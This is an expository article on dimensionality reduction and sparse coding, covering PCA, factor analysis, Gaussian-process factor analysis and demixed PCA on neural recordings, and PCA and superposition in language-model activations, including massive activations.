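# Dimensionality reduction and sparse coding in computational neuroscience and neural network interpretability

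## Brain recordings and network activations as tables of numbers

Dimensionality reduction and sparse coding are two families of methods for describing a large set of measurements more simply. Dimensionality reduction replaces many measured quantities with a few new ones that account for most of the variation. Sparse coding represents each observation as a combination of a few patterns from a long list, often longer than the list of measured quantities. Neuroscientists apply both methods to recordings of brain cells. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside trained artificial neural networks, apply them to the values these networks compute between input and output. Both fields start from a large table of numbers in which few individual columns have a clear meaning.

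### What the table contains

Each row of the table stands for one moment or one input, and each column for one neuron (a biological cell) or one unit (an element of an artificial network). A row with n entries is an activity vector, written x.

Much of the brain data comes from electrodes. *The geometry of cognition* (Bayones, Narain and Rossi-Pool, 2026) describes how these recordings become a table. An electrode outside the cells picks up voltage fluctuations. Software filters out the slow ones, marks threshold crossings as candidate spikes (the brief electrical pulses that neurons emit), and groups the candidates by waveform shape, so that each group ideally belongs to one neuron. This yields a list of spike times for each neuron. Analysts then slide a square or Gaussian window along the list to estimate a firing rate, and commonly average that rate over repeated trials. The result is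 an array with three axes (neurons, time and conditions), and laying the conditions end to end turns it into a table. The analyst chooses the window width and whether to average, and both choices affect what later methods find.

Calcium imaging measures spiking optically. Calcium rises inside a neuron when it spikes, and an indicator molecule turns the rise into fluorescence. Koh, Bishop and colleagues (2022) point out in *Dimensionality reduction of calcium-imaged neuronal population activity* that the fluorescence fades over hundreds of milliseconds to seconds. Each column is therefore a smeared trace of the spiking, with imaging noise added. Deconvolution, a calculation meant to undo the smearing, does not recover the spikes exactly. The paper's recordings covered 19 to 22 neurons from one brainstem nucleus of larval zebrafish and 133 to 319 from the visual cortex of mice. Other recordings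 now include thousands of neurons at once.

With an artificial network there is nothing to estimate. A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In a transformer, the dominant architecture for such models, every token has a vector of fixed length, the residual stream, which the layers update by addition. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the vector after layer ℓ as

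h_ℓ = h_0 + Σ_{k≤ℓ} (Attn_k + MLP_k).

Here h_0 is the token's initial vector. Attn_k is the contribution of layer k's attention module, which brings in information from other tokens. MLP_k is the contribution of the layer's multilayer perceptron, which transforms each token's vector separately. Copying h_ℓ for every token of a text gives a table with one row per token and one column per coordinate. Copying the values of the hidden units inside a perceptron instead gives a much wider table.

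### Directions in activity space

Such tables can be described geometrically, with each neuron or unit as one axis of an n-dimensional space. An activity vector x is then a point, and a recording over time traces a path. A direction is a vector d of length one, and reading the activity along it means taking the weighted sum d·x = d₁x₁ + … + dₙxₙ. Reading a single column is the special case in which one weight is one and the rest are zero.

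Single columns can be hard to interpret even when the activity as a whole is orderly. Suppose two neurons respond to the brightness of a light, a, and the pitch of a tone, b, and that their rates, measured from their averages, are x₁ = (a + b)/√2 and x₂ = (a − b)/√2. Each rate depends on both light and tone, so neither neuron alone is enough to recover a or b. But (x₁ + x₂)/√2 equals a and (x₁ − x₂)/√2 equals b, so the two rates together determine both variables exactly. The variables lie along orthogonal directions, rotated 45 degrees from the neuron axes.

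Some systems give more reason than others to expect each column of the table to have a clear meaning. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) calls a set of axes privileged when something about the architecture makes them special. The hidden units of a perceptron qualify because an activation function acts on each one separately, which can encourage features (properties of the input that the network represents) to line up with units. The residual stream doesn't qualify, because one could multiply its vectors by an invertible matrix M, build M⁻¹ into the weights that follow, and have the same model with entirely different coordinates. The architecture therefore gives no reason to expect the 212th coordinate of a residual stream to mean anything in particular. Biological neurons are more plausibly privileged, since each one emits its own spikes, but even a privileged axis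 may not be interpretable.

### Mixed selectivity and polysemantic units

Neuroscience and interpretability use different terms for a neuron or unit whose column in the table has several meanings. In neuroscience, a neuron has mixed selectivity if it responds to several unrelated variables or to their combinations. In *Mixed selectivity*, Tye, Miller and colleagues (2024) distinguish linear mixed selectivity, where the response is a weighted sum of the variables, from nonlinear mixed selectivity, where it is not. For example, a neuron with nonlinear mixed selectivity might fire to a picture only under one of two task rules. In interpretability, a polysemantic unit responds to several unrelated features. Barez and colleagues also require that changing the unit's activation must change the model's behaviour with respect to each feature.

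Rigotti, Barak and colleagues (2013), in *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks*, described neurons in the prefrontal cortex of monkeys that were tuned to mixtures of several aspects of a task. *Sequential neuronal processing of number values, abstract decision, and action* describes 691 prefrontal neurons, many of which were selective for more than one factor, such as both the first of two displayed numbers and the animal's eventual decision. The term "mixed selectivity" also applies to artificial networks that perform laboratory tasks. *A geometric framework for understanding dynamic information integration in context-dependent computation* reports that about 21.6% of units in a recurrent network trained to judge either colour or motion according to a cue were selective for both the rule and the sensory stimulus.

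Mixed selectivity and polysemanticity overlap in meaning, but the evidence for them differs. Experimenters looking for mixed selectivity choose the variables in advance and vary them independently, so they can use a regression to determine whether a neuron depends on both. Researchers usually identify a polysemantic unit by inspecting the texts or images that activate it most and judging them unrelated. That judgment is less reliable than it seems. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2021 result by Bolukbasi and colleagues, who found coherent patterns among the top examples for random directions about as often as for trained units.

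Interpretability researchers see polysemanticity as an obstacle, but many neuroscientists regard nonlinear mixing as useful. Suppose neurons respond to two yes-or-no variables, a and b. If every neuron responds to a weighted sum of a and b, the four possible situations sit at the corners of a parallelogram, and no straight line separates the two situations in which a and b agree from the two in which they differ. Adding one neuron that responds to the product ab lifts one corner out of the plane, and a flat boundary can then separate the two pairs. Rigotti and colleagues argued along these lines that nonlinear mixing raises the dimension of population activity and so lets a simple linear readout draw more distinctions. In some models, however, mixing makes the separate stimuli harder to recover, as in work by Orhan and Ma (2015) cited by Shi and colleagues.

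### Features as directions, and superposition

The most common alternative to reading single columns is to read directions, based on the linear representation hypothesis that each feature i corresponds to a direction dᵢ. When several features are present with strengths z₁, z₂ and so on, the activity vector is approximately the sum z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …. Elhage and colleagues stress that the features themselves may be complicated nonlinear functions of the input, such as whether a photograph contains a dog, and that only the step from features to activity has to be linear.

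In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) added an image network's activity vectors for a picture of an elephant and a picture of a pink ball, then compared the sum with the vector for a picture containing both. The two matched closely. Across ten such examples, the match beat the baseline in the network's activity but not in the raw pixels, though ten examples are too few to establish a general law. Barez and colleagues judge that linear probes and steering along single directions support a weak version of the hypothesis, that some concepts have linear representations, while counterexamples count against the claim that all do.

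A space of n dimensions has room for at most n mutually orthogonal directions, which seems to limit a layer to n separately readable features. It has room for vastly more directions that are almost orthogonal, however: for a fixed tolerance their number can grow exponentially with n. Superposition is the representation of more features than there are units, along directions that are not orthogonal. The cost is interference. Reading along dᵢ returns

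dᵢ·x = zᵢ + Σ_{j≠i} (dᵢ·dⱼ)zⱼ,

the wanted value plus a contribution from every overlapping feature that happens to be present. If features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, that second term is usually small.

Shi and colleagues work through the smallest case, which has two features and a single unit. Each feature is independently present (value 1) with probability p and otherwise absent (value 0), and the unit's activation is x = z₁ − z₂. A simple decoder can interpret a positive activation as the first feature and a negative one as the second. This rule fails only when both features are present and cancel, which happens with probability p². At p = 0.01, it recovers about 99% of the variance of each feature. The best linear readout recovers half, however rare the features are. A linear test can thus miss information that a slightly more flexible decoder extracts easily,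 so a claim about superposition depends on which decoder it assumes. The definition that Shi and colleagues adopt addresses this by requiring both overlapping directions and a single decoder that recovers every feature to a stated accuracy.

Elhage and colleagues showed that training can produce such arrangements. They trained small networks to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and reconstruct them with a rectifier, a function that sets negative values to zero. When the features were almost always present, the network represented the two most important ones in orthogonal directions and dropped the rest, much as principal component analysis would. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four of them as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

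Polysemantic units are not enough to establish superposition. The rotated light-and-tone example has two polysemantic columns but no superposition, and Lecomte and colleagues (2024) also found polysemantic units in trained toy models with spare capacity. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024) treat superposition as one hypothesised cause of polysemanticity, and Barez and colleagues still class it as a hypothesis for large language models. The term also has an older meaning. In 1990, the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky called a representation superpositional if the vector for a combination equalled the sum of the vectors for its parts, with no requirement that features outnumber units.

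### One equation, several methods

Collect the directions as the columns of a matrix D and the strengths in a vector z, and the linear picture becomes

x ≈ Dz.

If x has n entries and there are m directions, D has n rows and m columns and z has m entries. D stays the same for the whole table, while z changes from row to row. In sparse coding, D is called the dictionary and its columns are called atoms. The entries of z are variously called sources, factors, latent variables, or features. "Latent" is the safer word for what a method returns, because it doesn't imply a match with a feature of the brain or network.

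For any invertible m-by-m matrix R, the dictionary DR with the code R⁻¹z gives the same product as D with z, so infinitely many pairs fit the data equally well. A method has to add constraints to pick one pair, and the familiar methods differ in the constraints they add.

| Method | Constraint on D | Constraint on z |
|---|---|---|
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | Orthogonal columns of length one, at most n, ordered by the variance along them | Entries uncorrelated across the table; analysts usually keep only the first few |
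| Non-negative matrix factorisation | No negative entries | No negative entries |
| Independent component analysis | Linearly independent columns, at most n in the classical form; they need not be orthogonal | Entries statistically independent and not Gaussian |
| Sparse coding | Columns of bounded length; there may be more than n | Most entries zero for any one x |

PCA computes its directions from the covariances between the table's columns, and sparse coding finds its codes by balancing reconstruction accuracy against the number or size of nonzero entries. Each method's constraints reflect an assumption about the system. Non-negative factorisation suits firing rates, which cannot fall below zero, but not the residual stream, whose coordinates take both signs. For such data, researchers use a variant that keeps z non-negative and leaves D unconstrained. PCA and classical independent component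 analysis return at most n directions, so if a layer holds more than n features in superposition, neither method can recover them all. This is the main argument for overcomplete dictionaries, which have more atoms than the data have dimensions. Shi and colleagues caution that the extra atoms are only candidates, and their presence does not show that the network uses them.

### How the two kinds of data differ

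The same equation applies to both tables, but the network's table is more complete and accurate. A network's activations are the numbers it computes with, so a researcher can record every unit without measurement error. A brain recording includes only a small sample of neurons. Primary motor cortex has tens of millions, according to *Estimating the dimensionality of the manifold underlying multi-electrode neural recordings*, and an experiment captures hundreds or thousands of them. Often these neurons were not recorded at the same time. The 691 neurons in the number study, for example, came from two monkeys over many sessions. Researchers can align the rows of a table assembled from such sessions only by condition and time within the trial, so the table contains no information about fluctuations that the neurons shared on a particular trial.

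Rows are also scarce in brain recordings, because practical limits on an experiment restrict how often researchers can observe a population of neurons under the same stimulus or behaviour. *Targeted dimensionality reduction enables reliable estimation of neural population coding accuracy* (Heller and David, 2022) aims to reduce this problem. The shortage matters because most population methods depend on correlations between neurons, and 300 neurons form 44,850 pairs. By contrast, researchers can run a language model on as much text as their budget allows.

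Measurement can also add structure to the data. Calcium indicators decay slowly, which makes successive rows resemble each other even when the spiking does not, and smoothing spike trains has a similar effect. In simulations with known underlying signals, Koh and colleagues found that a method that ignored the decay recovered the signals well when they changed over seconds but poorly when they changed over tens of milliseconds.

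The fields also differ in how precisely researchers can intervene. To test a proposed direction d in a network, a researcher can replace the vector x at one layer with x + αd, for any strength α, and run the remaining layers on the result. The researcher can repeat the test on identical inputs with nothing else changed. Neuroscientists can stimulate or silence cells, but they cannot set a whole population to a chosen vector and hold everything else fixed.

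## Principal component analysis and its use on neural populations

Without that kind of control, neuroscientists learn about directions in activity space mostly by describing the activity that occurs during a task. Principal component analysis (PCA), one of their most common tools for this, finds a set of orthogonal directions. The first is the direction along which the data vary most, and each later one captures as much of the remaining variance as possible.

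### The calculation

Take a table with T rows (moments) and n columns (neurons). In practice, according to *A Tutorial on Principal Component Analysis* (2014), the computation consists of subtracting each column's mean and then finding the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix. If mᵢ is the mean of neuron i, the covariance matrix C has the entries

Cᵢⱼ = (1/T) Σₜ (xᵢ(t) − mᵢ)(xⱼ(t) − mⱼ).

Its diagonal holds the variance of each neuron, and the other entries measure how far two neurons rise and fall together. The variance of the data along a direction d of length one is dᵀCd. To maximise it without letting d grow, set the derivative of dᵀCd − λ(dᵀd − 1) to zero, which gives

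Cd = λd.

So d is an eigenvector of C, and multiplying both sides by dᵀ shows that the variance along d is the eigenvalue λ. A covariance matrix is symmetric and therefore has n orthogonal eigenvectors, which the analyst sorts from the largest eigenvalue to the smallest. The eigenvalues add up to the total variance of the neurons, so λₖ divided by that total is the fraction of the variance that direction k explains.

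The last step is projection. The code for an activity vector x has the entries zₖ = dₖ·(x − m), and keeping the first K of them gives the approximation

x ≈ m + z₁d₁ + … + z_K d_K.

PCA chooses the K directions that minimize the squared error over the table. Wu and Pillow (2025) define the method this way in *Reduced-rank regression for neural communication*. Some authors use "principal component" for the direction dₖ and others for the values zₖ. Below, "axis" means the direction and "component" means the values along it.

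For example, suppose two neurons each have a variance of 5 and their covariance is 4, so that C = [[5, 4], [4, 5]]. Multiplying C by (1, 1) gives (9, 9), and multiplying it by (1, −1) gives (1, −1). The eigenvalues are therefore 9 and 1, the axes are (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2, and the first axis explains 9/10 of the variance. If the neurons average 20 and 10 spikes per second and fire at 24 and 13 at some moment, their deviations are 4 and 3. The first component is then 7/√2 ≈ 4.95 and the second is 1/√2 ≈ 0.71. Reconstructing the rates from the first component alone gives 23.5 and 13.5, each off by half a spike per second.

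### Choices that change the answer

PCA's results depend on the units of each column. Doubling the first neuron's rate in the example changes the covariance matrix to [[20, 8], [8, 5]]. The angle between the first principal axis and the first neuron's axis falls from 45 to about 23 degrees, and the principal axis's share of the variance rises to 94%. In real neurons, the variance of a spike count grows with its mean. Mitchell-Heggs, Prado and colleagues (2022), in *Neural manifold analysis of brain circuit dynamics in health and disease*, warn that the leading axes may therefore mostly describe the most active cells.

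One remedy is to divide each column by its standard deviation, but this gives a nearly silent neuron, whose variation may be mostly noise, the same weight as a responsive one. With only two positively correlated neurons, it also puts the first axis at 45 degrees, however strong the correlation. A milder remedy is to take the square root of the spike counts, which makes the variance of Poisson-distributed counts roughly independent of their mean. Kobak, Brendel and colleagues (2016), in *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data*, instead left out the eight neurons across four datasets that averaged more than 50 spikes per second. They report that the square-root transform did not change their results qualitatively.

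Averaging over 16 trials reduces the variance of noise that is independent between trials to a sixteenth. But it also removes fluctuations that many neurons share on one trial and not on the next, so PCA cannot find them. Yu, Cunningham and colleagues (2009), in *Gaussian-Process Factor Analysis for Low-Dimensional Single-Trial Analysis of Neural Population Activity*, give the example of an animal judging an ambiguous stimulus. If its neurons jump between two firing states at a different time on every trial, the average can show a gradual drift between the states that did not occur on any trial.

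Pooling cells from different sessions has a less obvious effect. Suppose every neuron follows one signal s(t), scaled by a factor aᵢ, but the animal reacts a little earlier or later in each session, so that neuron i is shifted by a small time τᵢ. Then

xᵢ(t) ≈ aᵢs(t) + aᵢτᵢs′(t),

and the second term adds a new direction whose time course is the derivative of the signal. PCA now returns at least two components where the brain had one signal. Kobak and colleagues suspect this effect in one of their own datasets, where the second and third components related to the animal's decision resemble derivatives of the first. It is a relative of the false oscillations that PCA can produce from smooth data.

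The recording technique also affects what the first component captures. *A comparison of neuronal population dynamics measured with calcium imaging and electrophysiology* reports that changes over time accounted for 98.7% of the variance in the first component of electrode data. With the slow calcium indicator GCaMP6s, differences between trial types accounted for the largest share, at 60% or 45% depending on how the mice came to express the indicator. An analyst who kept only the first component would have described the two datasets quite differently.

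### Trajectories in olfaction, memory and sleep

Researchers have applied PCA to population recordings since at least 1995. Yu and colleagues cite a paper from that year by Nicolelis and colleagues, along with two from 2005. Much of the early work concerned smell. An odour sets off a sequence of activity across many neurons, and comparing all their spike trains across odours quickly becomes unmanageable. Researchers therefore drew the activity in each condition as a trajectory in a few dimensions, then compared the trajectories for different odours and for different concentrations, durations and sequences of odours. Some trajectories seemed to settle at a fixed point. Yu and colleagues stress that the researchers used these plots to generate hypotheses, then tested the hypotheses on the full recordings.

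Kobak and colleagues later applied principal component analysis to 832 neurons from the prefrontal cortex of two monkeys. In each trial, a monkey felt a vibration on a fingertip, waited three seconds, felt a second vibration, and pressed one of two buttons to report which had the higher frequency. The first vibration had one of six frequencies from 10 to 34 Hz, and the monkey could make one of two decisions, giving 12 conditions. Kobak and colleagues smoothed each spike train with a Gaussian window with a standard deviation of 50 milliseconds and averaged over correct trials. The first six principal components explained 69% of the variance in the averaged rates.

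The components changed strongly over the course of the trial, and several of them mixed frequency and decision. Older methods, which averaged the neurons significantly tuned to each variable or weighted neurons by regression coefficients, had given a simpler picture, with one component for the stimulus and one for the decision. But each pair explained only 22% or 23% of the variance. In an earlier study of the same kind of task, cited by Bayones and colleagues, Barak and colleagues (2010) compared the population's activity vectors at different times. They found that information about the first frequency lasted through the delay even though the vectors carrying it kept changing.

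PCA is also still used on continuous recordings. *Low-dimensional population dynamics in the brainstem gate REM sleep* applied it to brainstem neurons in six sleeping mice. The researchers added components until the variance explained on held-out data (cross-validation) stopped increasing, which happened at about 22 components and 66% of the total variance. The first two components explained 68% of the variance shared among neurons, or about 44% of the total. The 66% in the sleeping mice is not comparable to the 69% in the monkeys, because averaging had already removed most of the trial-to-trial noise from the monkey data.

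### Factor analysis: shared and private variability

PCA makes no distinction between variance that neurons share and variance that belongs to one neuron alone. The two-neuron example happens to hide the problem. Its covariance matrix could arise from a common signal that contributes a variance of 4 to each neuron, plus private noise with a variance of 1 in each:

[[5, 4], [4, 5]] = [[4, 4], [4, 4]] + [[1, 0], [0, 1]].

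Because both neurons have equal private noise, the first axis correctly gives them the same weight. If the first neuron's private noise variance rises from 1 to 7, the covariance matrix becomes [[11, 4], [4, 5]], with eigenvalues 13 and 3, and the first axis turns to (2, 1)/√5. The common signal still affects both neurons equally, but PCA now gives the noisier one twice the weight.

Factor analysis repairs this by giving every neuron its own noise variance. *Population activity structure of excitatory and inhibitory neurons* writes the model as

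x ~ N(μ, LLᵀ + Ψ).

Here μ holds the mean spike counts, L has one column for each shared factor, and Ψ is a diagonal matrix of each neuron's private variance. Only LLᵀ can produce covariance between neurons. The expectation maximisation algorithm fits L and Ψ together, and cross-validation sets the number of factors.

The covariances separate shared variance from private noise. If a third neuron receives the same common signal, so that every pair has a covariance of 4, the shared variance of neuron 1 is C₁₂C₁₃/C₂₃ = 4 × 4/4 = 4, and its private noise doesn't enter the calculation. Two neurons would not be enough, because their covariance matrix contains three different numbers and a one-factor model has four unknowns. The shared part is 4/11, or 36%, of neuron 1's variance and 80% of neuron 2's. *Deciphering neuronal variability across states reveals dynamic sensory encoding* uses this kind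 of percentage to measure how strongly neurons in the visual cortex vary together.

Yu and colleagues also compared PCA with factor analysis, in a simulation of two neurons whose underlying rates were perfectly correlated. The line PCA found tilted towards the neuron with the higher rate and larger noise, while the line from factor analysis was much closer to the true one. The distinction between shared and independent variability also affects counts of dimensions. *Scaling Properties of Dimensionality Reduction for Neural Populations and Network Models* points out that in a population of entirely independent neurons, a count based on the raw covariances keeps growing as neurons are added.

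Factor analysis treats whatever a neuron does alone as noise, so if only one recorded cell carries a signal, that signal is counted in the noise variance Ψ. It also assumes that each neuron's noise variance stays constant as its firing rate changes, which is why Yu and colleagues first take the square root of the spike counts.

### Gaussian-process factor analysis: smooth paths on single trials

PCA and factor analysis both ignore the order of the rows, so shuffling the moments in the table leaves the axes unchanged. This does little harm when the data are averaged over trials, but spikes on a single trial are so irregular that an analyst has to smooth them first, and the width of the smoothing window is often arbitrary.

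Gaussian-process factor analysis, which Yu and colleagues introduced, estimates the smoothing and the shared directions together. It keeps the linear model,

xₜ = m + Dzₜ + noise,

where xₜ now holds square-rooted spike counts and each neuron has its own noise variance. It adds the assumption that each entry of z changes smoothly. Apart from a small noise term, the correlation between the values of zₖ at times t and t′ is

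exp(−(t − t′)²/2τₖ²).

With a timescale τₖ of 100 milliseconds, a latent's values have a correlation of 0.61 when they are 100 milliseconds apart and 0.01 when they are 300 milliseconds apart. Each latent has its own fitted τₖ, so the model can capture both fast and slow signals.

The test data came from a monkey that planned and then made reaches to one of 14 targets while an array of 96 electrodes recorded from its premotor and motor cortex. The array yielded 61 units, each either a single neuron or a small group of neurons whose signals could not be separated. To compare methods, Yu and colleagues predicted each unit's activity from that of the others, on trials that had not been used for fitting. A method scores well on this test by capturing activity that the units share, not by describing noise specific to each unit.

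An earlier conference version by Yu and colleagues gives the results for one target. Factor analysis predicted the hidden neurons better than a probabilistic form of PCA, and both worked best with a smoothing window whose standard deviation was about 40 milliseconds. The new method outperformed both, using about ten dimensions for that target and between 8 and 12 across all 14 targets, but the plotted errors differ by only a few per cent. Much of a single neuron's spiking is unpredictable, which limits how far any method can reduce the error. In the journal paper's simulations, where the underlying time course was known, the new method outperformed the best method that smoothed first by tens of per cent.

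While the monkey planned a reach, single-trial paths that began in different places moved closer together, which averages could not show. Earlier work had inferred this convergence from a drop in variability across trials, but Yu and colleagues could observe it directly.

Smoothness is still an assumption, and how much smoothing helps depends on the signal. In their calcium-imaging simulations, Koh and colleagues also found that correcting for the indicator's decay without any smoothing made factor analysis worse on slow signals, because the correction removed smoothing that the sluggish indicator had provided. A method that both corrected for the decay and smoothed over time did well on slow and fast signals. *Flexible neural population dynamics govern the speed and stability of sensory encoding* used ordinary factor analysis instead of the Gaussian-process version so that the researchers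 could set the smoothing themselves.

### Demixed PCA: separating stimulus, decision and time

None of these methods uses what the experimenter knows about the task, so a component can mix stimulus, decision and time just as a single neuron can. Demixed PCA adds the task labels. It begins by splitting each neuron's activity into averages. Suppose that at a given moment a neuron fires at 10 and 14 spikes per second for the two decisions under stimulus A, and at 18 and 30 under stimulus B. The mean of the four is 18. The stimulus shifts the rate by 6 in either direction and the decision shifts it by 4. What remains, 2 or −2, is an interaction between the two. Doing this at every moment gives

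x = x_time + x_stimulus + x_decision + x_interaction + noise,

where x_time is the part that is the same in all conditions, and all four parts may change over the trial.

For each part φ, the method then looks for a matrix W that reads a few values from the full activity and a matrix D that rebuilds only that part. It minimises the sum over all data of

‖x_φ − DWx‖².

This error comes from variance in x_φ that the reconstruction misses and variance from the other parts that leaks into it. Kobak and colleagues minimise this error exactly with reduced-rank regression. In Wu and Pillow's description, this method first fits an ordinary regression, here from the full activity to x_φ, then runs PCA on the predictions and keeps the leading axes.

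PCA uses the same axis to read a component from neural activity and to reconstruct activity from that component. Demixed PCA can use a different axis for each. For example, suppose a stimulus value s moves the activity of two neurons along (1, 0), and the passage of time, with value c, moves it along (1, 1), so that x = s(1, 0) + c(1, 1). The dot product of x with (1, 0) is s + c, which mixes the two. The dot product with (1, −1) is s alone, because the effect of time cancels. But the stimulus-related activity lies along (1, 0), so reading out s and reconstructing that activity require different axes.

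Kobak and colleagues applied the method to four existing datasets.

| Task | Animals and brain area | Neurons | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing two vibrations | 2 monkeys, prefrontal cortex | 832 | 12 |
| Remembering the location of a square | 2 monkeys, prefrontal cortex | 956 | 10 |
| Telling odours apart | 5 rats, orbitofrontal cortex | 437 | 4 |
| Judging odour mixtures | 3 rats, orbitofrontal cortex | 214 | 8 |

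In every dataset, the demixed components explained almost as much variance as ordinary principal components. Kobak and colleagues measured separation as the largest share of a component's variance that came from any one of the four parts, which lies between 0.25 and 1. In the vibration task, this share averaged 0.55 for single neurons, 0.76 for the first 15 principal components and 0.98 for the first 15 demixed components. A method that optimises for separation should score high on this measure. The small loss of variance is more informative, because it means the directions for stimulus, decision and time already overlapped little.

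After a correction for noise, between 65% and 90% of the variance came from changes over the course of the trial that were the same in all conditions. Analyses that compare conditions usually discard this part. The weights also showed no evidence of separate groups of stimulus cells and decision cells, as a clustering algorithm found a single cluster of neurons in each dataset.

The individual datasets largely confirmed earlier findings. In the vibration task, the direction that represented the first frequency rotated during the delay. In the location task, monkeys had to report whether a second square matched the first. A fixed readout of the decision components classified 75% of held-out trials correctly, about as well as the best earlier method. Recordings made before the monkeys had learned the task contained no decision components. In the rats, the interaction between odour and choice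 corresponds to whether the choice was correct, and components for this interaction appeared before the reward arrived. With odour mixtures, one of these components varied with difficulty as the rat's confidence in its choice would be expected to.

The components are named after the labels, though, and these names can mislead. In the location task, the strong "interaction" components reflected the position of the second square, which is determined by the first position and the correct answer together. The 75% accuracy may also differ from what a real population would give, because the neurons came from different sessions and the test trials therefore lacked correlated noise, which can make decoding harder or easier.

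Demixed PCA also requires task variables with discrete values, and every combination of those values must occur in the data. Kobak and colleagues needed at least about 100 neurons to separate the variables satisfactorily. If neural activity varies with stimulus and decision along the same directions, no linear readout can separate the two.

### Why a single axis need not mean anything

Rotating the K directions that an analysis keeps, and the code with them, leaves the fit unchanged, as with any description of the form x ≈ Dz. The fit therefore determines only the K-dimensional subspace they span. PCA selects one set of axes within that subspace by also requiring the components to be uncorrelated and ordered by variance. This requirement is a convention for describing data, and there is no obvious reason to expect a brain to follow it.

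The principal axes can depend heavily on the choice of stimuli, as the two light-and-tone neurons show. Their firing rates deviate from their averages by (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2, where a is brightness and b is pitch. If a has a variance of 9, b has a variance of 1, and the two are uncorrelated, the neurons' covariance matrix is [[5, 4], [4, 5]], and the principal axes separate light from tone perfectly. If a and b are uncorrelated but both have a variance of 5, the matrix is [[5, 0], [0, 5]]. Every direction then has the same variance, so in a real recording the axes would depend on chance. If the variances stay at 5 but the experimenter tends to pair bright lights with high tones, giving a and b a covariance of 2, the matrix becomes [[7, 0], [0, 3]]. PCA then returns the two neurons' own axes, each a mixture of light and tone. The neurons respond to light and tone by the same rule in all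 three cases.

Factor analysis leaves the axes even less determined. Multiplying the loading matrix L by a rotation R leaves LLᵀ unchanged, so every rotation fits the data equally well. Yu and colleagues therefore convert the result into orthogonal axes ordered by the covariance they explain, and note that the sign of each axis is arbitrary. In Gaussian-process factor analysis, differences in timescale between the latent variables make some axes fit the data better than others, but converting to orthogonal axes mixes the timescales together.

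Conclusions about the subspace are safer than conclusions about individual components. Rotating the axes within the subspace does not change the distances between points, so if the trajectories for two decisions separate 300 milliseconds after a stimulus, they do so for any choice of axes. But the third component may ramp up during the delay under one choice of axes and not under another. Bayones and colleagues add that a subspace found by projection does not by itself establish a neural manifold, a term they reserve for a reproducible and possibly curved shape.

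To interpret a single axis, an analyst needs information beyond the covariances, such as task labels or a constraint like sparsity that rotating the axes would violate. Demixed PCA can use task labels to separate stimulus axes from decision axes, but when it finds several stimulus axes, it orders them by variance and makes them orthogonal, as PCA would. Kobak and colleagues found the second and third stimulus components in the vibration task hard to interpret for this reason. They suggested replacing orthogonality with another constraint, such as requiring each component to be active only during a limited part of the trial.

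## Principal components of artificial network activations

PCA works on a network's activations without any change to its algebra. The residual stream's coordinates are arbitrary, but this doesn't matter because rotating them rotates the principal axes too. A neuroscientist has to build the rows of the data matrix from the trials an animal completed, whereas an interpretability researcher can run any text, average the results in any way, or subtract one run from another. These choices largely determine what the first component, PC1, describes.

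### Three kinds of input

In the simplest table, each row is the raw activity vector of one token, and the components describe everything that varies across the text, including topic, syntax and position. In a table of condition averages, each row is a mean over many tokens from one condition, such as one character the model plays. Averaging removes variation within a condition, as trial averaging does in neuroscience. In a table of differences, each row is one activity vector minus another, taken from a pair of prompts that differ in one respect, such as honest and dishonest answers to the same question. Researchers use these differences to find a direction for a single concept.

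PCA subtracts the mean of the table and then finds the direction in which the data vary most, so applying it to difference vectors can remove the direction the pairs share. Suppose half the pairs differ by (3, 1) and half by (3, −1). Subtracting the mean difference, (3, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), so PC1 is (0, 1), perpendicular to the direction the researcher wanted. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) makes the same point about the ideal case in which every pair differs by the same vector. The mean of the differences recovers that vector, but PCA does not, because the differences do not vary.

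Two repairs are common. *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) multiplies each difference by +1 or −1 at random, which brings the mean close to zero. *EasySteer* (2025) describes a variant that subtracts each pair's midpoint from both members and keeps both, so each pair contributes plus and minus half its difference. In the example, PCA is then applied to a matrix proportional to [[9, 0], [0, 1]] and returns (1, 0), as intended. But if the pairs differed by (3, 5) and (3, −5), even the repaired version would return (0, 1), while the plain mean would still be (3, 0). The sign of a component is also arbitrary, so *EasySteer* flips it if the positive examples have the lower average projection.

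### Outlier coordinates

In raw token activations, one principal component often accounts for nearly all the variance. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) found that the first component accounted for between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten language models. The cause is massive activations, which are exceptionally large values in a few coordinates of the residual stream at a few tokens, often including the first token.

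A few tokens with extreme activations can account for most of the variance. If one coordinate equals 1,000 at one token in a hundred and zero elsewhere, and 999 other coordinates each have a variance of 1, the outlier coordinate has a variance of 0.01 × 0.99 × 1,000² = 9,900, or 91% of the total. In Qwen-2.5-7B, keeping only the first principal component (PC1) would explain 99.9% of the variance but omit the other 3,583 dimensions.

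*Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces the large values to a single channel in the input to one feed-forward block (another name for the perceptron in a layer). When that channel's value passes a threshold, the block's output contains massive activations. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that the resulting vector then keeps nearly the same direction and size across inputs and through the middle layers. Massive activations also create attention sinks, which are tokens that draw a large share of the attention from other tokens. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) proves that massive activations compress a layer's representations, and reports that sinks and compression appear together in models with 410 million to 120 billion parameters. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) describes a related problem,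 in which a few "rogue" coordinates dominate the cosine similarity between any two tokens.

Training produces this pattern. In Pythia-160M, a small language model, Delisle and Tan found that PC1 explained 5% of the variance at the input, 59% after layer 2 and 93% after layer 3. Its share stayed above 87% through layer 8 and fell to 6% after the final normalisation. In three untrained copies of the model, it remained near 4% or 5% throughout.

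The simplest remedy is to drop the offending tokens. Its success depends on the model, as PC1's share of the variance in five of them shows:

| Model | All tokens | Without the first token | Also without special tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
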